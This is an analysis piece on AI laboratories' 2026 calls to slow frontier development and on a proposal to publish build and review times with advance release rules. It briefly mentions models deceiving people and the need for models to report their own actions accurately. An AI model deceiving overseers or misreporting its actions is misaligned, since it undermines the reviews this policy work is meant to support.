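On Saturday 12 September the heads of the companies joined the calls for a slower pace, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wants companies to take enough time to make a model safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, but not to stop training. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed,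 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but left the details open. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI promised to do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety. Amodei thinks some of the coordination he wants would need government support to be legal.

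That support did not come in September. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and the White House did not want to lose its lead over China. Amodei argues that under a limit on self-improving AI, both countries would lose little strategic advantage if they each slowed from extremely fast to somewhat fast. He also ranks such a limit among the hardest things to agree on.

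The objection is strong against a long slowdown by one company, but weaker against steps that delay a release by weeks or cause some embarrassment. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on its own and released a successor 50 days later. Letting in outside evaluators would burden a company even less, but it may also achieve less. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other measures, such as requiring the company to fix what they find.

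### What delay costs

Review also delays useful models for the people who need them. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a needless delay of several months could lead to many deaths.

Delaying a release can also keep useful tools from defenders. Tse and colleagues note that defenders can adapt published models, run them on their own computers and respond to attacks without depending on a few suppliers. The June order shows the risk of such dependence, since everyone who used Fable 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access to it in one evening.

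A developer can partly answer this objection by giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing and Z.AI with GLM-5.3. Dependabot similarly exempts security fixes from its cooldown. But early access requires the developer to know whom to trust, which favours large organisations over the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software.

How long reviews delay customers also depends on whether the developer keeps working on the next model during each review. Suppose each review takes 30 days. If work continues, customers get every model 30 days later than they would have without review. If the developer has to finish each review before starting the next model, they get the sixth model 180 days later.

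### When the limit is knowledge

A more fundamental objection is that reviewers lack methods, not time. If nobody knows how to tell whether a model is safe, another month of testing will not lead to a better decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, has said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. This suggests that experience can make reviewers less sure of their earlier judgements.

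Amodei used to find this objection convincing. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying them would have taught researchers little about later dangers. He now thinks researchers can learn plenty from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is an informed judgement, but he doesn't estimate how much a month's delay would reduce the risk.

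Time has sometimes helped people understand a problem when they used it to investigate. OpenAI's staff understood the May warnings after an audit, and SecureBio found a weakness within a few days of getting access. Reviewers will learn nothing from a waiting period in which nobody does research.

The objection is much stronger against fixed waits than against gates. When a fixed wait ends, the model goes out whether or not anyone understands it. A gate requires a developer that can't show a model is safe enough to hold it back, narrow its use or find a better test. The difficulty is deciding how much understanding to require, since requiring a complete explanation would block every model now on sale.

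### Two clocks and a rule

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose making that decision before the pressure to release begins. Each laboratory would publish how long it took to build a new generation of model, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access took to check it. The team would have to establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the second figure "time to check" rather than "time to understand" because understanding may never be complete.

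The laboratory would also publish in advance what it must settle before its next major step, such as training or releasing a successor. It might have to finish certain tests, review serious incidents, and either resolve known uncertainties or openly accept them. The aim is to prevent review debt, the unresolved safety questions about one version that the developer carries into the next.

Such a rule would have made OpenAI's autumn releases easier to judge. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September. If it had said then how accurately its next model had to report its own actions, outsiders could have checked in November whether GPT-6.2 Astra met that standard.

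Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the ratio between build time and review time does not measure safety. Suppose one developer builds each model in 90 days and has it reviewed in 30, but every review leaves two serious questions open, so that after five models it has ten open questions. Another developer takes 40 days to build each model and 60 to review it, but settles every question before starting the next. The second developer is in the better position, even though its ratio looks less reassuring.

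They also expect companies to game the clocks. A company could start the building clock late, so that a short review looks adequate by comparison. It could define the review narrowly enough to exclude awkward questions, or declare it complete before the team understands the model. It could also clear all its debt by accepting every uncertainty.

The proposed remedy is for an independent supervisor to keep both clocks, store the original logs, audit a sample of decisions and publish every exception. No such supervisor exists yet, so for now laboratories would keep their own clocks and publish the definitions they used. Three of the proposal's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, which gives them some stake in the idea, as they disclose.

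A laboratory could publish both times and its rule next week, without anyone's permission and without slowing down. A binding duty to stop would disadvantage the first company to accept it, so Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that it take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed. Models with published weights would be harder to cover, because a supervisor inside the company can't oversee a model the company no longer controls. Their developers could still publish both times for every release, but any rule about unresolved questions would have to apply before the first download.
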